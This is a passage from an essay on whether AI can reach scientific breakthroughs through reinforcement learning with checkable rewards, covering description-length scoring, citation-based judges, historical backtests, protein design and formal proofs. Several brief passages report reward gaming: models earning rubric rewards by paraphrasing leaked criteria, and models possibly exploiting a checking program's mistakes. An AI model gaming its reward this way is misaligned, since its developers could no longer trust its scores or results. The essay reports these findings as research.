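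The parallel discovery slightly weakens the fifth premise. If two naturalists with similar reading and travels both took the last step, it can't have been very improbable, and a model with the same material might take it in some rollouts. But many other naturalists had read Lyell and did not take it. A score for the final theory would also have given no credit to the geology that made it possible.

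### Encoding the taste of good scientists

As a way around the problem, Patel suggested to Nielsen that the great scientists might have shared certain tastes, such as a liking for theories with few assumptions. If the same tastes worked in every period and field, developers could build them into AIs as a bias, and that might be enough even without a verification loop.

He raised the idea while discussing Newton, who is a difficult case for it. The economist John Maynard Keynes, who had acquired many of Newton's papers, found the unpublished work on alchemy and theology as careful and methodical as the *Principia*. Newton wrote nearly all of it during the same 25 years as his mathematics. If he used the same tastes in both, they worked very well in physics and badly in alchemy, so a reward for those tastes would have encouraged the alchemy as well as the physics. Einstein's tastes also seem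 to have worked better in 1905 than later, when he resisted the usual interpretation of quantum mechanics.

Nielsen answered more generally that scientists are clever and study what worked before, so they soon solve the problems that familiar methods can solve. The problems that slow science down are, almost by definition, the ones where those methods fail. If so, a model trained on the tastes behind past successes would be weakest on the problems where breakthroughs are most needed.

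He admitted that he was overgeneralising a bit, and the argument proves less than it seems to. A taste can fail on the hardest problems of one decade because scientists lack a measurement or a piece of mathematics, then work again once they have it. Nor has anyone applied every familiar method to every problem. An AI that did so cheaply might remove many bottlenecks that exist only because nobody had the time. Nielsen's reply is strongest for theories like quantum mechanics, which required people to give up assumptions that had always worked.

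His account of general relativity also suggests that part of scientific judgement can be checked quickly. Under special relativity, no influence can travel faster than light, but in Newton's theory gravity acts instantly at any distance. Einstein saw this conflict almost at once, without needing astronomical observations, and Nielsen calls it the forcing function for the new theory.

Particle physics has more cases like this. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a study of how automated discovery systems decide which explanations to accept, looks at eight new concepts in the Standard Model, the current theory of particles. In four of them, physicists started from a mathematical requirement rather than a measurement. For instance, they proposed the charm quark so that certain unwanted processes would cancel out, and experimenters found the particle later. A program might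 score theories against such requirements long before an experiment is possible. But checking for consistency can still leave more than one theory, since rival theories can also be consistent, as Lorentz's version of relativity was.

### Simplicity as a reward

The taste that scientists mention most often is simplicity, and there is a standard way to turn it into a number. The minimum description length principle prefers the theory that allows the shortest complete description of the data:

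total length = L(theory) + L(data given theory)

Both lengths are in bits. The first is the length of the theory written out in some fixed language, and the second is the length of what must be added to reproduce the observations exactly. Encoding an observation to which the theory gives probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, so an observation the theory makes certain takes none, and one it gives a probability of 1/8 takes three. A theory with many epicycles has a large first length and a small second one, while a crude theory has the reverse.

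The principle is closely related to Bayes's theorem. If a theory of length L has a prior probability proportional to 2^−L, the theory with the shortest total description is also the most probable. The principle therefore offers an answer to Mayo's complaint that Bayesians have no agreed way to choose priors.

In an invented example, two theories describe the planets. Theory A is elaborate and accurate. Theory B is half as long, but its predictions are worse, so correcting them to match the data takes more bits.

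| Invented figures, in bits | Theory A | Theory B |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of the planets | 400 | 200 |
| Planetary data given the theory | 500 | 750 |
| Total for the planets alone | 900 | 950 |
| Extra theory for falling bodies | 300 | 0 |
| Falling-body data given the theory | 500 | 550 |
| Total for both | 1,700 | 1,500 |

On the planetary data, A wins by 50 bits, which in Bayesian terms multiplies the odds in its favour by 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion. Once the data include falling bodies, A needs a separate law that takes 300 bits, while B's existing law covers them, so B wins by 200 bits. In a group of rollouts split evenly between the two theories, GRPO would give A an advantage of +1 in the first case and −1 in the second.

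This measures the value of unification, which Nielsen finds so compelling in Newton, as the number of bits saved by not writing a second law. The weakness of this approach is that the result depends on which data the developer counts together. Most scholars of the sixteenth century thought that the heavens and the Earth followed different laws, so a developer of that time would naturally have made them two separate tasks. One reader of Patel's essay similarly wrote that reinforcement learning needs a fixed objective, while scientists keep revising theirs.

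Counting all known data together helps only after someone has worked out what B implies for falling bodies, because the 550 bits in the table depend on that work. For the Sun-centred system, it took until Newton. In 1543 falling bodies would have counted against Copernicus, because most people expected a moving Earth to leave a dropped stone behind. Description length measures a theory as developed so far, and most of a new theory's eventual value may come from work that nobody has done yet.

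The choice of language also affects which theory is shortest. Switching languages changes a theory's length by at most the length of a translator between the two. That limit is fixed, so it hardly matters with enough data, but with a 100-bit translator, the switch could reverse one theory's 50-bit lead over another. In general, no program can find the shortest possible description of a set of data, so a developer has to use the shortest one found.

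Patel raised a different doubt with Nielsen, that someone who trained a neural network on observations of the planets in 1500 and then studied its workings might just find more epicycles. Nielsen suggested pressing the model for simpler and simpler explanations, and treating the complicated version as scaffolding. Patel replied that simplification could remove the least useful epicycles, but at some point the Sun has to replace the Earth at the center. He didn't think plain gradient descent, which adjusts a network in many small steps, would make that change, because it does not improve accuracy locally.

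This objection applies to a network whose parameters are the theory. A language model can write out a Sun-centred theory in one rollout and an Earth-centred theory in another, so it doesn't need a path of small improvements between them. It still has to propose the better theory some of the time, and that theory has to score higher.

A score for simplicity can also favor a description that contains no information about the system. *Null Controls* examines programs that look for a few variables to stand in for a system's full state. A common test of such a reduced description is whether its variables predict their own future. The researchers tried a description that replaces every state with zero. It predicts its own future perfectly, because the future is also zero, and it passed the test on 124 of 129 published chaotic systems. No description is simpler, so a score that combined simplicity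 with this kind of prediction would rank it first.

Minimum description length avoids this trap if the theory must reproduce the original observations, because a theory of zeros would leave all of them to be written out in full. The researchers similarly required each description to preserve certain observable quantities, but a person had again chosen in advance what to preserve. Together, the two tests accepted all 24 genuine reductions in a set of constructed systems and rejected all 72 empty ones. When a program had to find the reductions itself, the tests accepted only 17 of 24.

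### Accurate predictions without Newton's law

If simplicity is hard to score, a developer could reward a model only for prediction and hope that it finds the simple law by itself. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested this with planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They simulated 10 million solar systems under Newton's laws, recorded each planet's position at regular intervals, and trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next position. The transformer had 109 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position on solar systems it had not seen.

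To test whether the network had learned why the planets move, the researchers trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet. Newton's law says this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. A network that already used this law should need few examples. The researchers gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the others poorly.

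They then repeated the exercise with 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted the network's answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples. One, cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), does not contain the distance. When the program was applied to the answers of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

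The network learned by predicting sequences, not by RLVR, but the result matters for any reward based on prediction. A verifier that checked its predicted positions would have given it a nearly perfect score. The researchers found something similar in the board game Othello, where networks often reconstructed the board wrongly but had learned enough about it to list the legal moves correctly.

The planetary test may have been a little harsh. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but that mass has almost no effect on its path round a much heavier sun, so tracking it would do little to improve a network's predictions of position. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues that further training of this kind can corrupt the physics a model has already learned, in which case a bad answer afterwards doesn't prove that the knowledge was missing before. Still, it would be hard to explain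 five unrelated laws in this way alone.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in *From Kepler to Newton* and found that the network's design mattered a great deal. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol. It had to learn from scratch that neighbouring bins are close together in space. It learned this only roughly, so it could not work out distances and could hardly find a law that depends on them. Liu and colleagues gave their network continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. The network then fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had.

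One more change produced something like Newton's theory. Under Newton's laws, a planet's next position depends only on the last two positions and the acceleration:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The network continued the curve when its input covered a long stretch of the orbit. After the researchers limited the input to the immediate past, the network could no longer fit a whole ellipse and began to represent forces.

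This is good evidence that Patel's suggestion can work. The researchers built in a taste for explanations in which the future depends on the recent state rather than a long history, and the network went from describing orbits to something closer to explaining them. This taste is general rather than specific to gravity. But the researchers already knew that Newton's law was the answer when they chose it. An astronomer in 1620 would have had little reason to restrict a network to a small part of the orbit, because Kepler's ellipses fit so well.

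Developers can also use invented physics. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) places AI agents in invented worlds whose laws they must discover by experiment. An agent submits its law as a program, which the benchmark fits to data, along with a written explanation that a language model marks out of 10. In one world, with a budget of 16 rounds of experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 proposed an attraction inversely proportional to distance rather than to its square, as gravity would be in a flat, two-dimensional universe. Because the designers know the true laws, they can score an agent in minutes, and a developer could generate new worlds for training. However, Claude's law came from textbook mathematics. It would be much harder to design a world that required a concept nobody has thought of, because the designer would have to think of it first.

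### Judges trained on scientists' verdicts

Other researchers have trained models on what scientists already approve of, without defining what makes a theory good. They take the reward from a rubric, citations or experimental results.

A rubric is a list of criteria for marking an answer. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a system that extracts a research goal and a rubric from a published paper, has a model write a plan for reaching the goal, and uses the rubric to score the plan. In a study that took 225 hours of their time, machine learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of goals and approved 84% of the rubrics.

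Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PaperGym* that if a question and its marking criteria come from the same passage, the question can give away the criteria and a model can earn its reward by paraphrasing. They took the question from a paper's goal and background, and the criteria from its methods and experiments. This reduced the share of leaked criteria to 3.7%, compared with 11.9% to 34.1% in earlier datasets. In three-way comparisons, models trained on their data won 58.1% of the time, against 28.2% for models trained on a rival dataset.

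Under rubrics like these, a plan scores well if it resembles what successful researchers did. That is useful for teaching a model to include a control group, and most of science needs competent plans more than revolutions. But it doesn't reward good theories. Wang and colleagues include criteria for innovation, but these reward the innovation that the source paper already made, so a model with a better but quite different idea could score badly.

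Citations come closer to measuring an idea's influence. For *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 720,341 pairs of papers. The two papers in each pair were from the same field and about the same date, but one had received significantly more citations. The researchers used GRPO to train models to pick the more-cited paper from the titles and abstracts alone. In the tests, an answer counted as correct only if the model picked that paper in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%.

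Their best model scored 82.7%, up from 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a much more general model, scored 81.6%. Their best model also scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, which were later than any in its training data. A version trained only on computer science also improved in mathematics and physics. The gains held when both papers in a pair were linked to the same academic or covered very similar topics, so the model had not simply learned to recognise famous names or fashionable subjects.

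The researchers then used a smaller judge to train a second model to propose ideas. The model wrote several ideas for each starting paper, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. Nobody carried out the proposed research, but a panel of three language models preferred the trained model's ideas to the untrained model's 81.5% of the time. When the researchers repeated the training with a judge that had never seen the citation data, the figure was still 73.0%. So most of the improvement came from training against a judge, even one without citation data, and the citations added less than nine points.

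Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as all the citations it will ever receive, but they can train only on those it has received so far. They acknowledge that some papers are ignored at first and become influential much later. Their judge also predicted peer reviewers' scores (88.5%) and the attention papers received online (86.3%). They take this as a sign of general scientific judgement, but one would expect the same results from a model that has learned what researchers currently like. Such a model would have rated Copernicus poorly, because he had so few followers in his own century.

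Tao's view that an idea's value depends partly on who takes it up makes the distinction less sharp. If a concept becomes fruitful because many people build on it, then predicting what they will build on is part of predicting its value. But popularity can't make a theory true, so a theory's citations measure opinion about it. Citations come closer to measuring worth when the idea is a tool or a definition.

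A third group of judges learns from experiments. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) gives a language-model system two ideas from AI research and asks which performed better on a set of benchmarks. On 45 difficult pairs, the system was right 64.4% of the time, while groups of five experts were right 48.9%, no better than chance. The paper suggests using the system as a reward model. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), training on such pairs raised a small model's accuracy from 20.1% to 77.1%. The starting accuracy was far below chance, so part of the gain probably came from learning to answer in the required format.

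These judges depend least on opinion because they learn from results rather than from people's views of those results. They still depend on the benchmark, because an idea wins by scoring higher now on an existing measure. A new approach that starts out worse than its rival would therefore lose, just as it would under a direct check.

They also seem to work less well outside AI research. *SciPredict* (2026) asked models to predict the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences, and they were right 14% to 26% of the time, against about 20% for human experts. More importantly, the experts could tell which outcomes they were likely to predict correctly. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable without an experiment to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time however confident they were. A developer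 could therefore use the experts' confidence, but not the models', to decide which experiments to skip. If such a model served as the reward, training would also reinforce its mistakes, and its confidence would not help to find them.

### Past discoveries as a test

Labels for a judge could come from the history of science. Historians know which theories of 1543 or 1815 succeeded, so a developer could give a model only the evidence available at the time and reward it for reaching the successful theory. Checking the model's answer would take seconds rather than centuries, but the method requires a model that does not already know which theory succeeded.

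Telling a current model to act as if its knowledge stopped earlier doesn't work. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that the model still draws on later knowledge, especially when the connection to the question is indirect. *Null Controls* gave a language model pairs of theories and asked which one reinterpreted the existing theory, in the way that Einstein reinterpreted Lorentz's equations. The model was right 87% of the time with the real names included and 48% of the time with neutral names, where chance was 50%. Even with neutral names, it recognised relativity every time, apparently from the shape of the equation. The test covered only five episodes and one fairly small model, so the result is suggestive at most, but it looks much more like memory than judgement.

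A more thorough solution is to train a model from scratch on old text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. They want to find out whether such models can arrive at inventions that came after their cutoff, such as the helicopter or Alan Turing's theory of computation. They also quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

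Talkie is nowhere near that. In one test, the researchers showed it examples of Python, a programming language from decades after its cutoff, and asked for new programs. It solved a few problems, all with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In its best-known success, it turned a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus, which suggests some grasp of what an inverse is. But a failure to find relativity would be weak evidence about the limits of AI, because the model is small and its training text is poor. Old books have to be scanned, and the researchers found that, for the same amount of computing, training on text from conventional scanning software gave only 30% of the performance of training on text that people had transcribed. They hope to collect over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the first ChatGPT.

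Even talkie contains some information from after its training cutoff. It can refer to the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War, and an earlier version could list Franklin Roosevelt's laws. This information gets in through misdated documents and through new introductions and footnotes in modern editions of old books. Later training adds a subtler modern influence. The researchers used a current model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge talkie's answers, and after this training the earlier version wrote in bulleted lists like a modern chatbot.

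Other projects have the same difficulty. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests for leaks with 2,344 events dated between 1700 and 2025, and notes that even a correct answer about an event before the cutoff may come from a modern account of it. The model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* lists a last stage called "discovery RL", so its developer has tried reinforcement learning for this purpose. According to the card, the standard version of the underlying model includes some text from after 1900, which is why this one has a separate base.

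Finding leaks in a model's answers is no easier. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) counts an answer as leaked only if it contains the exact name of something released after the cutoff that the model couldn't have invented independently. This rule avoids false accusations, but it misses a model that lets a remembered result guide its answer without naming it. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) also tests a simple program, with no language model in it, that searches old astronomy abstracts for pairs that disagree about the same object. The program can't draw on remembered results, yet the study found that its questions anticipated later research to some extent. Disagreement in the literature is therefore a clue to where the next results will come, and a computer can score it.

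In November 2026 Patel proposed a much harder version of the test. A critic had objected that AI progress depends on good measures, and that defining them is most of the work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answered that some measures of general ability don't depend on any particular training method. One of his examples was how quickly an AI that has seen only text up to 1700 can work out general relativity.

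The choice is striking from someone who argued in May that breakthroughs of this kind can't easily be verified. The two positions are compatible, because general relativity has already been verified and a computer could compare a proposed equation with Einstein's. But the date makes the test hard to interpret. A reader in 1700 could know Newton's laws, but not the drift in Mercury's orbit, the theory of electromagnetism or the geometry of curved spaces, all of which came in the nineteenth century. General relativity depended on these at least as much as Darwin depended on Lyell. An AI that failed might lack judgement, or it might only lack this later knowledge. An AI that wrote down the right equation would have no observation to confirm it. Hassabis's date of 1911 keeps all of this in the text and removes only the last step, so it would better test the judgement that Patel thinks nobody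 can write down.

Either version would soon stop working as a training method. GRPO needs thousands of tasks, and there have been few scientific revolutions as large as relativity. If a developer rewarded a model for coming closer to Einstein's equation, the scores would gradually reveal the answer, and the developer would need another revolution to test whether the model had learned anything more general.

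## Kinds of research where answers can be checked quickly

There may be too few scientific revolutions to train on, but most research is not revolutionary. One reader objected that biological experiments can be fairly fast, and expected them to get faster if researchers could first simulate the molecules at high speed and then repeat only the promising experiments in a test tube.

Even within biology, some measurements take a day and some trials take a decade, so it is more useful to classify research by how long its tests take than by its subject.

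### Time, cost and clarity

Three properties of a test affect how useful it is for training. The time it takes limits how many rounds of feedback a developer can get, one after another. Its cost limits how many attempts the developer can score in each round. The third property is how clearly the result decides the question, and Bayes's theorem gives a way to measure this. A result multiplies the odds on an idea by:

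P(result if the idea is right) / P(result if the idea is wrong)

A result that is equally likely under two hypotheses multiplies the odds between them by 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. Every observation of a planet was equally likely under Copernicus's system and a version of Brahe's with the same orbits, so none could favor either system. If a clinical trial has an 80% chance of detecting a drug that works and a 5% chance of passing one that doesn't, a success multiplies the odds that the drug works by 0.80 / 0.05, or 16. A failure multiplies them by 0.20 / 0.95, or about 0.21.

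The figures in this table are only rough:

| Test | Time | Cost | Rounds in ten years | What the result decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer check of a formal proof | Seconds to a day | Almost nothing for a short proof | 5 million, at a minute each | Whether the statement follows from the axioms |
| Simulation | Seconds to weeks | Computing time | 3,650, at a day each | What the program's assumptions imply |
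| Protein binding | Days to weeks | Perhaps hundreds of dollars | 520, at a week each | Whether the protein sticks to its target |
| Clinical trial | Years | Often tens of millions of dollars | 3, at three years each | Whether the treatment helped the patients in the trial |
| Fundamental physics | Years to centuries | Up to billions of dollars | 1 or none | Often only that something in the theory or its assumptions is wrong |

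DeepSeek's R1-Zero needed about 650 rounds of feedback, so protein binding is somewhere near the practical limit for that style of training. Fundamental physics can have all three problems at once. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists first detected one in 2015, using instruments that cost about a billion dollars.

Simulation can be fast, but its results are only as good as the program. In a 2025 description of an earlier protein model, OpenAI wrote that tests run only on a computer are often of limited value because improvements there may not carry over to the real world. Simulating molecules can also be slow. A standard simulation advances about two femtoseconds per step (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second), so following a protein for one millisecond takes about 500 billion steps. A computer that runs 100 million steps a day would need almost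 14 years. Special-purpose machines are much faster, but many processes that interest biologists last far longer than a millisecond.

Answers can be checked quickly in much of laboratory biology. Medicine is different, because the question that matters is what happens to patients. Drug development typically takes 10 to 15 years in the United States, according to heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind*. Researchers would like to use quicker measures instead, but these can be badly misleading. Pfizer's drug torcetrapib raised patients' levels of HDL, the "good" cholesterol, by about 70%, which looked very promising for their hearts. In 2006 the company stopped a trial with some 15,000 patients because more of those taking the drug were dying. A verifier that measured cholesterol would have given torcetrapib a very high score, so evidence in biology can mislead, as it did when it counted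 against Copernicus.

Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, makes a similar distinction between mathematics and medicine. In mathematics and in the search for better programs, a computer can check a candidate solution with negligible effort, often as soon as it appears. This has allowed methods that produce and score huge numbers of candidates to improve the known bounds on problems open for decades. In the biomedical sciences, each test is slow, costly and only partly informative, so an AI scientist has to reason over days or months and learn from sparse, delayed and noisy feedback. Laboratories have already confirmed findings from several such systems, but Zitnik describes the full loop, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, as still often anecdotal.

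A partly informative test can still be useful if researchers can repeat it enough times. If an experiment gives the right answer 60% of the time, each result changes the odds by a factor of 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. Moving from even odds to 100:1 requires twelve more positive results than negative ones, which would take about 60 experiments on average. If each experiment takes a week, testing one hypothesis would take more than a year, unless the researcher can run them side by side. Repetition also helps only with random errors, so repeating the cholesterol tests would not have corrected the wrong answer they gave about torcetrapib.

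### AlphaFold and the price of its data

AlphaFold is the obvious example of AI succeeding in biology. It uses the order of amino acids in a protein chain to predict the shape the chain folds into. When Patel asked about verification loops in science, Nielsen cited AlphaFold as an example that should make people hesitate.

In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, he credited most of its success to data from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures that laboratories have measured. Researchers obtained these structures by scattering X-rays off protein crystals, recording how atomic nuclei respond to magnetic fields, and imaging frozen proteins with electron microscopes.

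If Nielsen's "several billion" dollars means three billion, the 180,000 or so structures cost about $17,000 each. R1-Zero's training used more than five million scored attempts. If each score had required a new structure at that price, scoring alone would have cost about $90 billion.

AlphaFold didn't need new experiments during training because it learned from protein structures that people had already measured. (Its main training method was not RLVR, but direct adjustment of the network to bring its predictions closer to the known structures.) Once a laboratory has measured a protein, a computer can quickly compare any number of predictions with that measurement. The Protein Data Bank, which stores these structures, is a very expensive example of the advance work that, as Wei pointed out, can make a task easier to check. Laboratories still had to do the slow experiments, but they did them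 before AlphaFold existed and needed to do them only once for each protein.

This is encouraging for fields with a large archive of reliable measurements but discouraging for others. Another reader of Patel's essay called AlphaFold an unusually good case for AI. Proteins in living cells have to fold quickly and the same way every time, and evolution has produced an enormous variety of them. Few other scientific questions have so many separate examples with such exact answers.

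Nielsen somewhat understates the AI's contribution, though. The data were necessary but clearly not sufficient, since the archive was open to everyone and many groups had trained models on it for years with much poorer results. AlphaFold also later predicted more than 200 million structures, over a thousand times as many as laboratories had measured.

Patel then asked whether such a model counts as a scientific explanation. General relativity can be written in a few equations, yet it also explained Mercury's orbit. AlphaFold has about 100 million parameters by Patel's count, and he doesn't expect it to apply beyond its subject in this way.

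Nielsen gave three possible answers. The conservative one is that an explanation should account for a lot with as few adjustable numbers as possible, so AlphaFold is a useful model but explains nothing. The second is that the model may contain many small explanations, which researchers could extract by studying its internals. Something like this may have happened in chess. Some experts noticed that Magnus Carlsen changed his style considerably after researchers published analyses of AlphaZero's play, although nobody has publicly confirmed the connection.

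His third answer, which he finds the most interesting, is that these models are a new kind of object that people should take seriously as explanations. He compared them to an equation a hundred pages long. A physicist who arrived at one in 1920 would have given up, but a physicist today can keep calculating with software such as Mathematica and sometimes reaches a simple answer. People can also merge models or distil a large one into a smaller one, which might turn an unreadable model into one they can use and perhaps understand.

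If the first answer is right, AlphaFold would be a great practical success with no new concept in it, and Patel's argument would still hold. If the second is right, a model trained on quick checks could contain a discovery that nobody has noticed, and somebody would still have to find it. That may be difficult, as Vafa and colleagues found when they looked for Newton's law in their planetary network. If the third is right, a breakthrough need not be short enough for a person to hold in mind, which would change the question.

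### Proteins designed by a general model

Designing a new protein differs from predicting the shape of an existing one because there may be no measured answer to compare the design with, so somebody has to make the protein and test it.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory tests of proteins based on designs by GPT-6.2, a general-purpose model that worked by reasoning and writing code. The model had to design small proteins that bind to five target proteins, each with a role in disease. For one target, a receptor called IL-7Rα, it first proposed ways a small protein might fit together with the receptor. It then wrote and ran programs to explore shapes and amino acids that would support such a fit.

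GPT-6.2 designed the proteins' three-dimensional shapes, then specialised biology models supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test (凤凰网, *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本*, 2026). OpenAI's partner, the protein company Onava, made and tested 322 designs and detected binding in 35 of them (10.9%).

All five targets had at least one success, but the counts varied widely. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists 18 for IL-17A, 8 for VEGF-A, 5 for PD-L1, 3 for IL-7Rα and 1 for TrkA. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported a success rate of 19%. The comparison is rough because the two tests used partly different targets.

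A second experiment tested sequences rather than shapes. The models rewrote the loops that nanobodies (small, simple antibodies) use to bind their targets, and 128 of 182 new versions (70%) bound. They also redesigned fragments of five antibodies used in medicine, and 179 of 272 new versions (66%) still bound. These rates are much higher than in the first experiment, presumably because the starting proteins already bound their targets.

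A success rate near 11% would suit RLVR fairly well. If each design had the same 10.9% chance of binding, about 40% of groups of eight would contain no successes and give GRPO no training signal. The other 60% would contain both successes and failures. With groups of 16, the share with no successes falls to about 16%. The obstacle is that the tests are slow and expensive, as laboratory experiments generally are. For a target as hard as TrkA, though, most groups would probably contain no successes.

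A binding test is also only the first of several tests a possible drug needs. oaoage notes that specificity, stability, biological activity and safety all remain to be tested. A protein that sticks to everything would pass the binding test but fail on specificity, which is enough to rule it out. A developer who trained only on binding might well get more such proteins. She could add a quick second test against other proteins, but binding tests can't show whether a patient will recover.

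OpenAI also ran tests that required no laboratory. In one of them, MotifBench, a model builds a protein around a fixed structural feature. OpenAI's latest internal model succeeded on 43.7% of its designs, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2's three-dimensional designs scored slightly below RFdiffusion's. These tests are fast enough for RLVR, but they use other software to check the designs, so a model trained on them could learn to exploit that software's mistakes. OpenAI acknowledges that memory may also have helped on some of the benchmarks.

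None of this required a new theory of proteins, so it is evidence against the broad reading of Patel's title but has little bearing on his claim about conceptual breakthroughs.

### What a robot laboratory can speed up

If experiments are the bottleneck, a developer could try to automate them. A robot can work at night, repeat a procedure exactly and handle many samples at once. This lowers the cost of each test and lets a model try more designs per round. It does less to shorten each round, because the time required often depends on the material being studied. Human cells in a dish divide about once a day and a laboratory mouse lives for about two years, so testing whether a drug makes mice live longer takes years even with many robots.

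Automation also needs an automatic way to read the results, and this can fail, as it did at the A-Lab, an early example that researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory described in 2023. Robots there mixed powders, heated them and measured the products with X-rays. Software judged whether the target compound had formed and, if not, chose another recipe. The researchers reported that the lab made 41 of the 58 compounds it attempted in 17 days.

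The following year, a group of chemists that included Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave examined each product and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The automatic reading of the X-ray patterns was unreliable, and the predictions behind the targets often didn't account for disorder. Two solids can contain the same elements in the same proportions, with the atoms in strict order in one and mixed at random in the other. In several cases, the "new" ordered compound was probably a known disordered one.

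The robots had done the chemistry quickly, so the weak part was the verification software. If a developer had used its output as rewards, training would have taught a model to propose compounds that the software would wrongly classify as new. Better software can fix this kind of error, and specialists found it within months, whereas astronomers needed most of a century to find the mistake in Brahe's measurements of stars. But finding the software's error still required someone who knew the chemistry to check the results.

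Zitnik describes a near-term division of labour in which AI continuously reviews hypotheses against new results and records which hypothesis was behind each result, while scientists choose which experiments to run. That choice matters more when tests are expensive, because a laboratory with a budget to test 300 proteins needs good candidates from the start, whereas a model that can make a million attempts can propose many bad ones.

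### The mathematical results of autumn 2026

Mathematics has no such constraint. A computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. If checking were all that mattered, mathematics would be the best field for RLVR.

On 8 September OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids such as water, and the problem was whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth. It need not, because it can break down, or "blow up", in a finite time. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) describes the debate that followed the announcement over whether mathematics was about to be "solved", as many people have said of chess.

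In October AI proved a large part of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the whole hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) explains the hypothesis by comparing the number of primes up to n with the number expected if each whole number x had a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Under the hypothesis, the true count never differs from the expected count by much more than √n. For n = 1,000,000, the expected count is about 78,630 and the true count is 78,498, a difference of about 130, while √n is 1,000.

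The October result had limited the error to roughly n^(7/8). For n = 10²⁴, that allows an error of about 10²¹, whereas the full hypothesis allows only about 10¹². The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, said that forecasters still expected a proof around 2035 one week before it came. He argued that the same methods should make AI very good at anything that people can definitely test. Patel's first premise leads to much the same expectation, and the disagreement is about how much of science people can test that way.

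*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes how Rubinstein checked a proof of about 17 million lines of Lean that had no paper to explain it. He compiled all 175,187 files and ran them through Lean's kernel, the small program that accepts or rejects each step. He then used a second, independently written kernel to check the 1,484,729 declarations (definitions, lemmas and theorems) that the main results depend on. All the checks finished by the day after the proof was announced and found no errors.

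On the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft of a proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. A specialist had been reading it for months. About eight hours after the draft went online, Vakil added that several people, with help from AI models, had reported problems in it. Even in mathematics, a proof in ordinary language can be slow to check, so quick checking is limited to proofs already written in a formal language.

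### What the check leaves out

Even a formal check depends on some human preparation. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists four questions from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: whether the formal statement matches the one mathematicians care about, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem as stated, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. Software can largely answer the last three. The first was easy to answer for the Riemann hypothesis because Lean's main mathematical library, Mathlib, already contained a formal statement of it, but nobody can prepare such a statement for a concept that doesn't exist yet.

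A correct Lean proof also doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared the Lean and written versions of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and found that they did not correspond. The theorem is true either way, but someone who reads the written proof to learn why may be studying an argument that the computer never checked. An RLVR reward based on Lean would depend only on the formal proof, not on the explanation.

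Terence Tao saw much of the problem's value in the explanation. In a post five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) wrote that the answer would make little practical difference, because engineers and weather forecasters already simulate fluids well and know the limits of their methods. He valued the problem mainly because working on it could produce ideas for further progress, and he worried that a mostly AI-generated solution might "contaminate" it as a source of them.

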